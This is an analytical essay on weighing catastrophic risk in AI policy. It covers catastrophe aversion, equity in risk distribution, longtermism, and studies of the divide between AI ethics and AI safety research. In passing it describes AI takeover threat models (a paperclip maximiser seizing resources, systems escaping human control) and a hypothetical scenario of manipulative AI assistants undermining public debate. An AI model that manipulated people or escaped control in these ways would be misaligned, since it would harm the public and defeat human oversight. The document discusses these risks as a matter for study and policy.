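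Survey participants tend to prefer a gamble that could kill more people to a smaller certain loss of life. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people made hypothetical choices about other people's lives. Three show catastrophe aversion, thirteen show the opposite and three are mixed. In one series of choices by Fischhoff, at least 70 per cent of participants preferred the gamble. The wording can reverse such preferences. When Tversky and Kahneman described two programmes against a disease by the number of people who would die, 78 per cent chose the gamble. When they described the same programmes by the number of people saved, 72 per cent chose the certain outcome. Most of the studies involved fewer than 1,000 lives, so they provide little evidence about how people would weigh extinction. But they undermine the claim that regulators need to give catastrophes extra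 weight to reflect what the public wants.

It is also not always worse for people to die together. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, a family of four must fly and knows that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which one. Each person's chance of survival is the same however the family splits up. But if they fly together, nobody is likely to be left mourning the others. The US president and vice president, by contrast, travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive.

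Giving large disasters extra weight also means saving fewer lives on average. Suppose a regulator can either prevent 100 of A's deaths every year or reduce the probability of B's disaster by 5 per cent, which would save an expected 50 lives a year. With a power of 1.2, the reduction in B counts as about 1,250 and the reduction in A as 100, so the regulator would choose to reduce B and save half as many lives in expectation. Over the first 50 years, this choice would probably look even worse, because there is about a 99.5 per cent chance that B would have killed nobody in that time even without the reduction.

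A further objection to limit lines, made by Evans and Verlander (1997) in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, is that they are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. For example, a rule might permit, over a million years of operation, at most 1,000 accidents with 10 or more deaths, 100 with 100 or more, and 10 with 1,000 or more. Plant X, with 800 accidents that kill 10 people each, 80 that kill 100 and 8 that kill 1,000, would pass despite causing 24,000 deaths. Plant Y would cause fewer than half as many deaths (11,000) but fail, because its only accidents are 110 that kill 100 people each. Evans and Verlander would instead minimise the average harm from accidents. A regulator could still treat large accidents as especially bad, but would have to add up the harm from every accident a plant might have.

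Doubts about the probabilities may be a better reason to worry about large accidents. In the curves in Charles Sturt University's *Societal fatality risk levels*, American reactors look a thousand times less likely to kill people than dams do, but the dam curve comes from real accidents and the reactor curve from calculations. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared such calculations with financial losses from nuclear incidents between 1957 and 2011. Safety analysis predicted an upper bound on the damage, but the recorded losses were more extreme. Above about $30 million, a loss ten times as large was only about five times as rare. When losses follow that pattern, the rarest and largest accidents account for most of the expected damage, even without extra weight. A regulator who suspects that calculated probabilities are too low should correct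 them rather than add weight for size, which would hide the reason for the adjustment.

### Losses without recovery

A power of 1.2 makes harm grow smoothly with the number of deaths, but the possibility of recovery can disappear suddenly. If 10 million out of eight billion people died, the survivors could rebuild and try to prevent another disaster. The last 80 million people are only 1 per cent of the population, but if they died too, there would be no recovery and no later generations.

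This is the best argument for treating extinction differently from other disasters, though it doesn't justify giving extra weight to every large accident. How much the argument matters depends partly on values. Someone who thinks that people who will never be born lose nothing may count extinction as eight billion deaths and no more, while someone who values humanity's whole future may consider it far worse.

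Smaller groups can also suffer permanent losses, which ethics researchers have in mind when they call threats to particular communities "existential". These losses can happen in a single event or gradually. If a flood kills all 500 speakers of a language, the language disappears. It would disappear just as completely if, over sixty years, one family after another stopped teaching it to their children.

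### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks that humanity as a whole could also be lost gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts gradual existential catastrophes caused by AI with decisive ones, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. The standard example of the decisive kind is a machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and takes over the world's resources to do it. The philosopher Toby Ord treats catastrophes in general as "a single decisive event".

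In the accumulative kind, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which fake evidence and manipulative AI assistants have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and people censor themselves because they think governments are watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth.

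Civilisation could survive each of these problems on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable financial markets crash. Riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The argument depends on how the disruptions interact. Suppose the yearly chance of collapse is 1 in a million, and four disruptions each multiply it by ten. An agency that studied any one of them alone would find that it adds 9 in a million, and the four estimates would add up to 36 in a million. Together, though, the disruptions raise the chance of collapse to 1 in 100, more than 250 times what the agencies would expect from adding up their estimates. Experts who each assess one kind of risk can overlook what happens when the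 risks combine, which Kasirzadeh calls "the risk fragmentation problem."

If the four effects only add up, the chance of collapse is 37 in a million, and estimating each effect separately misses nothing. Small disruptions could even make society stronger, as when a city buys generators because of a short blackout. Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for temporary recoveries, but its overall trend is downwards. It is a factual question which of these patterns is realistic, and Kasirzadeh recommends investigating it with computer simulations.

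One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as was clear when COVID-19 grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. Trade and schooling resumed, and the same connections that spread the virus also carried vaccines. Kasirzadeh explains how a collapse might begin in more detail than why the survivors could never rebuild.

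The other objection is that nobody can track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is an advantage, because it is realistic and shows where monitoring is necessary. But a realistic theory can still be hard to test, and Kasirzadeh leaves open how to identify the thresholds beyond which disruptions become critical. Until someone identifies them, people can argue over whether society has passed one, just as they can over Richards and colleagues' checkpoints.

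The two kinds of catastrophe would need different precautions. For the decisive kind, Kasirzadeh suggests central controls on advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons. For the accumulative kind, separate bodies could watch different parts of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for dangers to the whole banking system. Some AI laws count only the damage from a single incident, so they would be little help with the accumulative kind.

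### Structural risk

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) criticises the habit of sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, such as a system that malfunctioned or a criminal who abused it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend also looking at structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings that make harmful choices more likely, just as it may be more useful after an avalanche to ask why the slope was so steep than who set it off.

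AI can change that structure even if it works perfectly and nobody misuses it. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country find another's hidden missiles, the second country might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this with the argument that railway timetables helped cause the First World War by forcing governments to choose quickly between full mobilisation and none.

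Incentives in turn influence AI. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Early reports attributed the crash to its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that frequent braking would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit. More engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressures.

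Calling a harm "structural" can make it harder to hold anyone responsible. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on LessWrong, Rohin Shah observed that the word suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. At Uber, engineers chose to disable a brake, and managers ran the company that pressured them. The pressure explains their decisions but does not necessarily excuse them. Assigning responsibility matters to ethics researchers, who often want a named company to answer for its products.

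### A common cause or a new label

Kasirzadeh hopes that the accumulative account will bring the two communities together. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns about existential risk differed from Timnit Gebru's concerns, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harms that concern Gebru could become existentially serious as they accumulate.

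Kasirzadeh keeps the safety community's definition of an existential catastrophe and changes only the route to it, so the argument does more than rename social problems. Ana and Ben, the foundation's two assessors, could add collapse through accumulated disruptions as a new row in their table, and might disagree about its probability. They might also find projects that help with several rows. Better security for power grids would prevent ordinary blackouts now and could make a later collapse less likely, so someone who doubts that machines will ever escape human control could still support it for both reasons.

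Other projects would gain very little. An audit of hiring software may spare thousands of women an unfair rejection, but it probably does almost nothing to prevent a collapse. Kasirzadeh concedes that not every social risk has existential implications, and built the scenario from risks that could affect whole systems. Discrimination appears in it mainly as unfair profiling by surveillance systems. If the foundation ranked social harms by how much they contribute to collapse, it would put many of the central concerns of AI ethics near the bottom.

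Structural risk covers more of those concerns, since a biased hiring tool and a nuclear crisis can both result from bad incentives. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe give accidental algorithmic bias as an example of a problem that single companies or countries can deal with. Many ethics researchers would disagree, because they trace bias to unjust institutions that no single company controls. And the foundation can't decide which of two harms to prevent first just by knowing that they have similar causes.

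Ana could accept everything Kasirzadeh says about collapse and still object to preventing collapse as the reason for helping the rejected women. If simulations showed that unfair hiring has no effect on society's resilience, someone who paid for the audits only to prevent a collapse could stop. Ana would keep paying for them because the employer would still be treating the women unfairly.

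## Unjust distribution and total loss

A calculation of expected harm leaves out the unfairness that makes Ana keep paying for the audits. The result is the same regardless of who suffers, who profits and whether the victims agreed to take the risk. Ethics researchers often object to these omissions. A safety researcher can reply that the total harm matters too, because a large enough loss would include everyone. Both concerns are reasonable, but a single decision can't always satisfy both.

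### Who bears the risk, who gains and who agreed

Hansson imagines a polluting factory in Sweden. The country's economic gain is larger than the total damage to health, so the factory passes a standard comparison of risks and benefits. But the people who live nearby bear all the damage and get a much smaller share of the gain. *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980), by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, describes the same pattern in large projects such as power plants. A hiring tool can also create this pattern when it saves the employer hours of reading but wrongly rejects some applicants, who miss out on a job.

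In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking inside a chemical factory and only one repairman can stop it. If the manager sends him in, he will fix the leak but has a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion straight afterwards. If the manager lets the gas out instead, the repairman is safe, but each of 10,000 people nearby has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected toll is 0.9 deaths if he goes in and 10 if he doesn't. Anyone who always minimises expected harm has to send him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because sending the repairman would be unfair and infringe his rights.

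Part of this reluctance may arise because the repairman is a particular person, while the ten neighbours are a statistic. Hansson notes that societies pay far more to save trapped miners than to prevent the same number of anonymous deaths, and that this is hard to defend when the suffering is equal. But consent also matters to people in this case. If the repairman volunteers, most of the objection disappears, even though he is just as identifiable and just as likely to die.

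Intention matters as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares throwing a brick at someone from a tall building with throwing one without checking whether anybody is below. A court would treat these acts differently even if both bricks were equally likely to hit someone. Hansson adds that it matters morally whether people who hope to earn a fortune risk their own lives or somebody else's.

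### Equal shares and shared fates

In *Equity and Public Risk*, also published in 1980, Keeney proved that sharing a risk equally, as fairness may seem to require, can conflict with another reasonable aim, avoiding many deaths at once.

Suppose two neighbours, Kim and Lee, live beside a factory, and a safety plan has to divide a total risk of 0.2 between them. If Kim's chance of dying is p, Lee's is 0.2 − p. Keeney assumes that the risks are independent, so that one death makes the other neither more nor less likely. The chance that both die is then:

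p × (0.2 − p)

If Kim bears the whole risk, this is 0.2 × 0, or zero. If they share it equally, it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, which is the highest value it can take. The first two rows of the table show what happens to the other outcomes:

| How Kim and Lee share the risk | No deaths | One death | Two deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim bears all of it | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Equal and independent risks | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
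| Equal risks, and they live or die together | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Equal risks, and at most one of them can die | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.2 |

If Kim and Lee share the risk equally and independently, instead of Kim bearing all of it, the chance that both survive rises by one percentage point, and so does the chance that both die. Someone who particularly wants to prevent a double death should therefore let Kim bear all the risk.

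A little algebra shows how deep the conflict goes. Let D₁ be the badness of one death and D₂ the badness of two, and suppose that nothing else counts. The equal split is better only if:

0.18 × D₁ + 0.01 × D₂ < 0.20 × D₁

This simplifies to D₂ < 2 × D₁. Anyone who prefers the equal split on these terms must believe that two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one. A regulator who gives large accidents extra weight believes they are more than twice as bad. If the regulator raises the number of deaths to the power of 1.2, two deaths count as about 2.3. The equal split then scores 0.203 and the unequal one 0.200, so the regulator would put the whole risk on Kim.

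People who want Kim and Lee to share the risk want them to have the same chance of dying. Few of them think that the second death matters less than the first. The main lesson of Keeney's proof seems to be that nobody can express a concern for fairness by changing the weight given to large accidents, because a count of deaths doesn't show how the risk was divided. A person can care about both fairness and avoiding double deaths, but then has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

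Surveys suggest that many people will accept a greater chance of many deaths for the sake of equality. Rheinberger and Treich describe a study by Keller and Sarin in which 100 islanders face a fatal disease and there isn't enough serum to protect them all fully. A health officer can give everyone a small dose, leaving each islander with a 10 per cent chance of dying, or give double doses to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5 per cent chance and the 50 southerners with 15 per cent. Both plans lead to 10 expected deaths, but the equal plan makes very high tolls slightly more likely. Of the 53 participants, 52 chose the equal plan.

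In a reply to Keeney, Hammerton and colleagues (1982) reported the opposite tendency. They asked whether it would be better to lose one unidentified person out of 100 for certain, or to expose all 100 to independent 1 in 100 risks of death, which would have a 26 per cent chance of killing two or more people. Of 118 participants, 100 preferred the certain loss, but when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 out of 53 preferred the gamble. The question is also a poor test of attitudes to unequal risk, because the victim was unidentified and each person therefore arguably had a 1 in 100 chance of dying under either option.

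Keeney's conflict depends on the risks being independent, as Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out. They describe the link between two risks by a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the risks are independent and 1 when Kim and Lee always live or die together. If each has a 0.1 chance of dying, the chance that both die is:

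0.01 + 0.09 × ρ

With a correlation of 1, the chance that both die rises to 0.10, as in the third row of the table. With the lowest possible correlation, −1/9, it falls to zero, as in the last row. That could happen if the factory tossed a coin to decide whether to store its gas beside Kim's house or Lee's. Kim and Lee would face equal risks before the toss, but a leak could kill only one of them, so equalizing their risks would not add any chance of both dying.

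For large populations, the links between risks matter far more than the effect Keeney discovered. If each of 100 million people independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year, about 1,000 will die, and the toll will almost certainly stay below 1,200. Millions die at once only when something links their risks. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a car navigation system that could make drivers' risks more equal by making up for differences in skill, but could also crash all the cars on the same day because of a single software fault.

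Human extinction is the extreme case of the third row, with eight billion people instead of two. Everyone has the same chance of dying and meets the same end, yet almost nobody believes extinction would be perfectly just. Justice must therefore also depend on things other than equality, such as whether people agreed to the gamble and who stood to gain from it.

### Fair chances and fair outcomes

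*Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* distinguishes fairness before the event, which concerns people's chances of dying, from fairness after it, which concerns who dies. A decision can be fair in one sense and unfair in the other.

Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, imagine a country of 100 people who live in two cities of 50. There is a 20 per cent chance of a hurricane, which is equally likely to destroy either city. If the government spends its whole emergency budget on the first city, its residents are safe, but everyone in the second has a 10 per cent chance of dying. If it divides the budget, everyone has a 5 per cent chance. Under both plans, there is a 10 per cent chance that 50 people will die and a 90 per cent chance that nobody will. Dividing the budget therefore spreads the risk more fairly without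 changing the probability of either death toll. But if the hurricane comes and the protection fails, it will still kill everyone in one city and nobody in the other.

Their next example keeps everyone's chances equal and changes the outcomes. Four passengers are on a sinking boat with a lifeboat built for two. They can draw lots for the two places, so that exactly two die, or all four can climb in, with an even chance that the lifeboat sinks and everyone drowns. Either way, each passenger has a 50 per cent chance of dying and the expected death toll is two. Someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome will prefer drawing lots, while someone who wants the passengers to share one fate will prefer that they all climb in. People who put a high value on shared fates may even think it better for soldiers to patrol together than alone, because death is easier to face in company.

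Equal chances may not be enough to satisfy the people who lose. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that a good justification to them also includes a true statement that they could easily have won. A coin toss usually meets this condition, but an opaque hiring tool may not. Two equally qualified applicants may have seemed equally likely to pass beforehand, but if the software always gives the same answer to the same application, the one who failed would have failed every time.

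In his talk *Against Fair Chances*, the philosopher Nir Eyal rejects the idea that risks themselves can be fair or unfair. One reason to agree is that a chance of survival seems to be worth very little to someone who dies anyway. But if people draw lots for places in a lifeboat and the captain secretly rigs the draw, they seem to have a complaint, even if the same number survive. Unless the complaint is only about the deception, it must be about their chances.

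### Losses and wrongs

Suppose one hiring tool rejects 20 qualified applicants at random because of a technical fault, and another rejects 20 qualified women because they are women. If the applicants all wanted the same kind of job and had similar prospects elsewhere, the total loss is the same in both cases. But an employer who knowingly uses the second tool also discriminates, which is a wrong in addition to the loss.

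Wrongs and losses can occur separately. A woman rejected by the second tool may find a better job a week later, but the employer still treated her unjustly. Conversely, a hurricane can destroy a city without wronging anybody.

Many people who think in terms of rights believe that a benefit to others doesn't make a wrong less serious. If the manager forces the repairman into the factory, he wrongs him just as seriously whether 10,000 or 20,000 people live nearby. Numbers still matter, since wronging 2,000 women is worse than wronging 20, and some defenders of rights would override one person's rights to save enough others. But they would say that the manager still owed the repairman something, such as an apology or support for his family.

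Rights are harder to apply when harm is possible but not certain. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before the risk alone counts as a violation. If people had a right not to be exposed to any risk, nobody could drive through a town without permission from all its residents. A cut-off, say at one in a million, seems arbitrary, since we don't allow people to steal a penny just because the amount is small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may impose risks on each other as part of a fair exchange. Kim may drive past Lee's house if Lee may drive past Kim's and both are better off in a society with cars.

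Biased hiring software fails this test when the employer gets the savings, men get more of the jobs and qualified women get little in return. The test also applies to catastrophic risk. A company that takes a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone exposes each person on Earth to a 1 in 100 chance of death. Hansson reports that proposed thresholds below which a risk of death is no longer a concern are usually 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and rarely above 1 in 10,000. The company's gamble would be 100 times even that figure. Almost none of the people at risk would have agreed to it, and the owners would probably gain much more than most of them. Ana could therefore object to the gamble for the same kind of reason she objects to the hiring tool, without adding up deaths.

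### The case for the total

Adding up the deaths gives a further reason to object:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

A 1 per cent chance of killing all of the about 8 billion people alive now amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the population of Germany. This figure depends on the 1 per cent estimate, which many ethics researchers would reject. At 1 in 100,000, the expected toll would be 80,000.

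People who add up deaths also care about fairness, in that they count every death equally, whether the victim is rich or poor, near or far away. The economist John Harsanyi defended using totals by asking which arrangement people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Someone who had an equal chance of being the repairman or any of the 10,000 neighbours would want the manager to send the repairman in, because their own chance of dying would be about 1 in 11,000 if he went and about 1 in 1,000 if he didn't.

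The philosopher John Rawls thought that people in such a position, knowing nothing about their chances of being anyone in particular, would make the worst position as good as possible. In the factory, this rule would protect the repairman, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of death is much better than a 90 per cent chance. Both thought experiments are of limited use in real disputes, because the repairman knows who he is and might reasonably ask why he should die because of a choice he would have made if he hadn't known.

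Concern for the worst-off can also be a reason to prevent catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites research suggesting that smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to kill most crops, though some scientists doubt that the effect would be so severe. In such a famine, families who already spend most of their income on food would probably go hungry first, and rich countries could outbid poor ones for the remaining food. Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, but a 1 per cent chance of it means 10 million expected deaths among the poorest billion people, so someone who cared only about them would still have a strong reason to reduce that risk.

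### What longtermism adds

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most. For longtermists, the worst thing about extinction is that it would prevent an enormous number of future people from living good lives. Suppose that if humanity survives, eight trillion people will live after us, a thousand times as many as are alive today. Ben's research, which by his figures lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, would then in expectation save 8,000 present lives and make 8 million future ones possible.

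If only totals counted, those numbers could justify a government accepting a million deaths today to reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. Shulman and Thornley, who want governments to do much more about catastrophes, say this longtermist argument "overshoots". It would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept them.

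In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments have enough reason to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. For the next hundred years, they mostly rely on Toby Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent, which leaves a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is about 1.85 per cent per decade. Since at least five out of nine billion people would die, the average American's chance of dying this way in the next decade is about 1 per cent, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

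Some of these inputs are very uncertain. Ord's figure for AI is a personal judgement, open to the same doubts as any other forecast of extinction, and the calculation assumes that a full-scale nuclear war would kill five billion people. Shulman and Thornley reply that their conclusion often holds as long as the risk is above some low value. Without AI, the same method still gives each American about a 0.45 per cent chance of dying in a catastrophe in the next decade. That is a reason to prepare for pandemics and nuclear war, but it gives people who think the danger from AI is negligible no reason to spend money on reducing that danger.

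To compare such risks with the cost of reducing them, governments often put a price on small changes in the chance of death. Rheinberger and Treich mention a figure from the US Environmental Protection Agency of about $8 million per life. At that rate, a programme that lowered everyone's risk of death from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent would be worth $800 per person, so a government should fund it if it costs less than that per person. The calculation leaves out future people. Shulman and Thornley believe that a policy based on it would still reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. In their view, longtermism would mainly add projects that do little for people today, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, and governments should fund those if their citizens are willing to pay.

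The best-known attack on longtermism from AI ethics is a 2024 paper in which Gebru and Torres treat it as one of a "TESCREAL" bundle of seven ideologies. The bundle also includes transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance human beings. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes are still widespread among those who want to build it. In their view, this leads to systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while developers use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

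An idea's origins don't show whether it is true. Future people could matter a great deal even if eugenicists were among the first to say so. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label explains anything, since it covers a loosely connected group of beliefs. Someone can hold one of them without the rest.

Gebru and Torres make a stronger point when they warn about how such ideas are used. 100,000 unfair rejections look trivial next to eight trillion future lives, and a company that claims to be protecting the future can easily present its critics as small-minded. But this criticism applies to people who let totals override everything else. A longtermist can believe that future people matter enormously and also that nobody may wrong present people for their sake. The case for preventing 80 million expected deaths also doesn't depend on longtermism.

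In the paper, Gebru and Torres advise researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of attempting a single system that supposedly knows everything. This advice would also appeal to many people who fear extinction, and a researcher who worried only about loss of control might give it too.

### Justice inside the measure or outside it

If expected harm leaves out justice, analysts could try to add it to the formula, for example by counting a harm twice when it falls on a disadvantaged group. Economists have developed more careful versions of this idea, and Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013) compare several of them with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which gives no extra weight to anyone.

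Rheinberger and Treich show what such measures do with three simple cases. Each involves two people and a coin toss, and in each the expected toll is one death:

- Together: both people live if the coin lands heads, and both die if it lands tails.
- By lot: the coin decides which of the two dies.
- Doomed: the second person dies whichever way the coin lands.

| What the measure takes into account | How it ranks the cases |
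|---|---|
| Expected deaths only | All three are equal |
| Extra concern for people with the worst chances | Together and By lot are equal, and both are better than Doomed |
| Dislike of unequal outcomes | Together is best, and the other two are equal |
| Dislike of many deaths at once | By lot and Doomed are equal, and both are better than Together |

Many people would say By lot is fairer than Doomed, but only the second measure ranks them that way. Many would also see some difference between Together and By lot, which that measure scores equally. An analyst can combine several concerns in one formula, as *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* does, but must then choose how much weight to give each. Even a formula that includes each person's chance of dying and the probability of every possible death toll can leave something out. Gajdos and colleagues construct a case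 in which three factory work schedules have the same figures for all of these but differ in which workers are likely to die alone.

None of these formulas includes consent or discrimination. Analysts could add a penalty for each, but the total would become hard to interpret. A score of 300 might mean that 300 people lost something, or that 150 people did and a penalty doubled each loss. Readers who disagreed with the weights would have to undo them to find out what people would lose.

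It seems better to keep most questions of justice out of the measure of risk and to report more facts beside it. A risk assessment can describe who is likely to suffer, who gains and who agreed to the arrangement. Whether the arrangement is fair is a question for risk evaluation, where people can argue about it openly. This separation also prevents confusion, because if Ana called the hiring tool "riskier" only because its victims are women, Ben might think she meant that it made more mistakes.

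Rheinberger and Treich describe regulators who already work in two steps, first rejecting any option that exceeds a limit on risk and then comparing the costs and benefits of the rest. Limiting the risk to each individual can express a concern for fairness, because it gives some protection against sacrificing a few people for the good of the many. At the chemical factory, a limit of 1 in 100 would stop the manager from sending in the repairman. But a limit of 1 in 10,000 would rule out both options, and the manager would still have to do something about the gas. Rheinberger and Treich complain that such limits have little theoretical basis, which matters in a case like this because someone has to decide when to make an exception.

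If the measure leaves out justice, busy ministers may read the total and ignore the details, so the facts about distribution should appear next to the total. Ana and Ben could add columns to the foundation's table for who would gain and who agreed to the risk. For the hiring software, they would write that employers gain and that applicants had little choice. For an AI system that might escape human control, they would write that its developers and their customers gain most, and that almost nobody else agreed to the risk.

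## What studies show about the source of the disagreement

Ana and Ben can find out where they disagree because the foundation makes them fill in the same table. Real researchers seldom do this, so the evidence about them is less direct. Some studies examine what the two communities publish and who coauthors with whom. Others collect people's probability estimates or analyze their public arguments. Publications can show that two groups work on different problems, but not that they believe different things about the same problem.

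### What each community writes about

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers from AI ethics with 1,780 from AI safety. (Kasirzadeh is the philosopher who described accumulative catastrophes.) The ethics papers are all those published at two conferences, FAccT and AIES, up to July 2025. Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference of their own, so the safety papers come from an existing collection and from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

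Some topics belong almost entirely to one side. Only the ethics papers used words connected with injustice, racial disparity, facial recognition and lack of recourse (having no way to challenge an automated decision), while words connected with catastrophic risk, technical bugs, backdoor attacks and errors on data unlike the training data appeared only in the safety papers.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers can study the same topic for different reasons. Both study how to explain what AI systems do, but ethics researchers are more likely to ask whether a rejected job applicant gets an explanation she can act on, while safety researchers are more likely to look inside the model for signs of what it will do next. Both also want better governance, but ethics researchers mainly want it to establish who is liable, and safety researchers mainly want it to make systems reliable.

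To find out how often papers deal with the other field, the two researchers had a language model score each one from 1 to 4 in two respects: how directly it engages with the other field's positions, and how far it combines the two fields' ideas. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high. Leaving out 19 papers whose full text was not online, they sorted the rest into four groups:

| | Combines the fields' ideas little | Combines them a lot |
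|---|---|---|
| Engages little with the other field | Disengagement: 95.4 per cent of papers | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers |
| Engages a lot | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields, but the scores don't measure intent. A paper on errors in facial recognition that never mentions an AI takeover gets the same low score whether its authors despise safety research or had no reason to bring it up. Similarly, papers on heart surgery rarely discuss skin cancer, and nobody concludes from this that surgeons and dermatologists are in conflict.

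The exact percentage is also uncertain. The researchers checked the model's scores on all 172 papers that it had first placed outside the disengaged group, but on only 100 of the more than 3,300 that it had called disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. The figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where the reasons persuaded them, so the later figures don't compare independent judgements. Still, disengaged papers would be a minority only if the model had wrongly called about 1,600 papers disengaged.

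Radical confrontation accounts for 1.48 per cent of ethics papers and 0.34 per cent of safety papers. Some of the confrontational ethics papers argue that fears of losing control assume AI systems work better than they often do. Others argue that talk of future threats draws attention away from present harm. These are different objections, one about how well AI systems work and the other about which harms get attention.

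Flat rejection of a risk was rare. A second language model recorded the judgements in the 163 papers outside the disengaged group about each risk or remedy they discussed. Of these 1,254 judgements, about 71 per cent were endorsements, 26 per cent were endorsements with conditions, and only about 17, just over 1 per cent, were objections. These figures may understate disagreement, because someone who thinks a risk is imaginary may see no reason to write a paper about it.

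The two fields overlap most often on which values AI systems should follow. Between a quarter and just over a third of the papers in the two high-engagement groups deal with moral reasoning, and a similar share deal with training models on human preferences. Each topic appears in only about a tenth of disengaged papers. Some of the engaged papers use a safety technique to answer an ethical question, such as whose values a model should learn. Others question whether conflicting values can be combined into a single training target, a dispute that estimating the probability of extinction could not settle.

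The sample provides less evidence about the other explanations of the conflict. It contains no posts from social media or forums such as LessWrong, where people are often blunter than in conference papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also set aside moral worldviews, private funding and lobbying. They concede that money and politics may be the main causes of the confrontations they counted.

### Who works with whom

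In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined co-authorship to test whether the two communities work together even if they study different topics. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 216 keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

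The main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one community. If the specialists chose their co-authors at random, about half would.

That figure is less simple than it looks, because many authors aren't specialists. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used keywords from both lists, and the published percentages seem to leave no room for them. By the study's count, 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' collaborations are with other ethics researchers. Suppose that 100 collaborations cross the divide. There must then be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, which gives an overall share of:

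(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1 per cent

This matches the published figure exactly, and it counts every collaboration as within safety, within ethics or between the two. So the calculation must either leave out the mixed authors, who are the majority, or assign each of them to a side.

Some of the mixed authors may be less mixed than they seem, because the safety keywords include "autonomous systems", which might easily appear in an ethics paper about driverless cars. Even so, a figure that leaves out half the regular authors can't show that the whole field consists of two closed camps.

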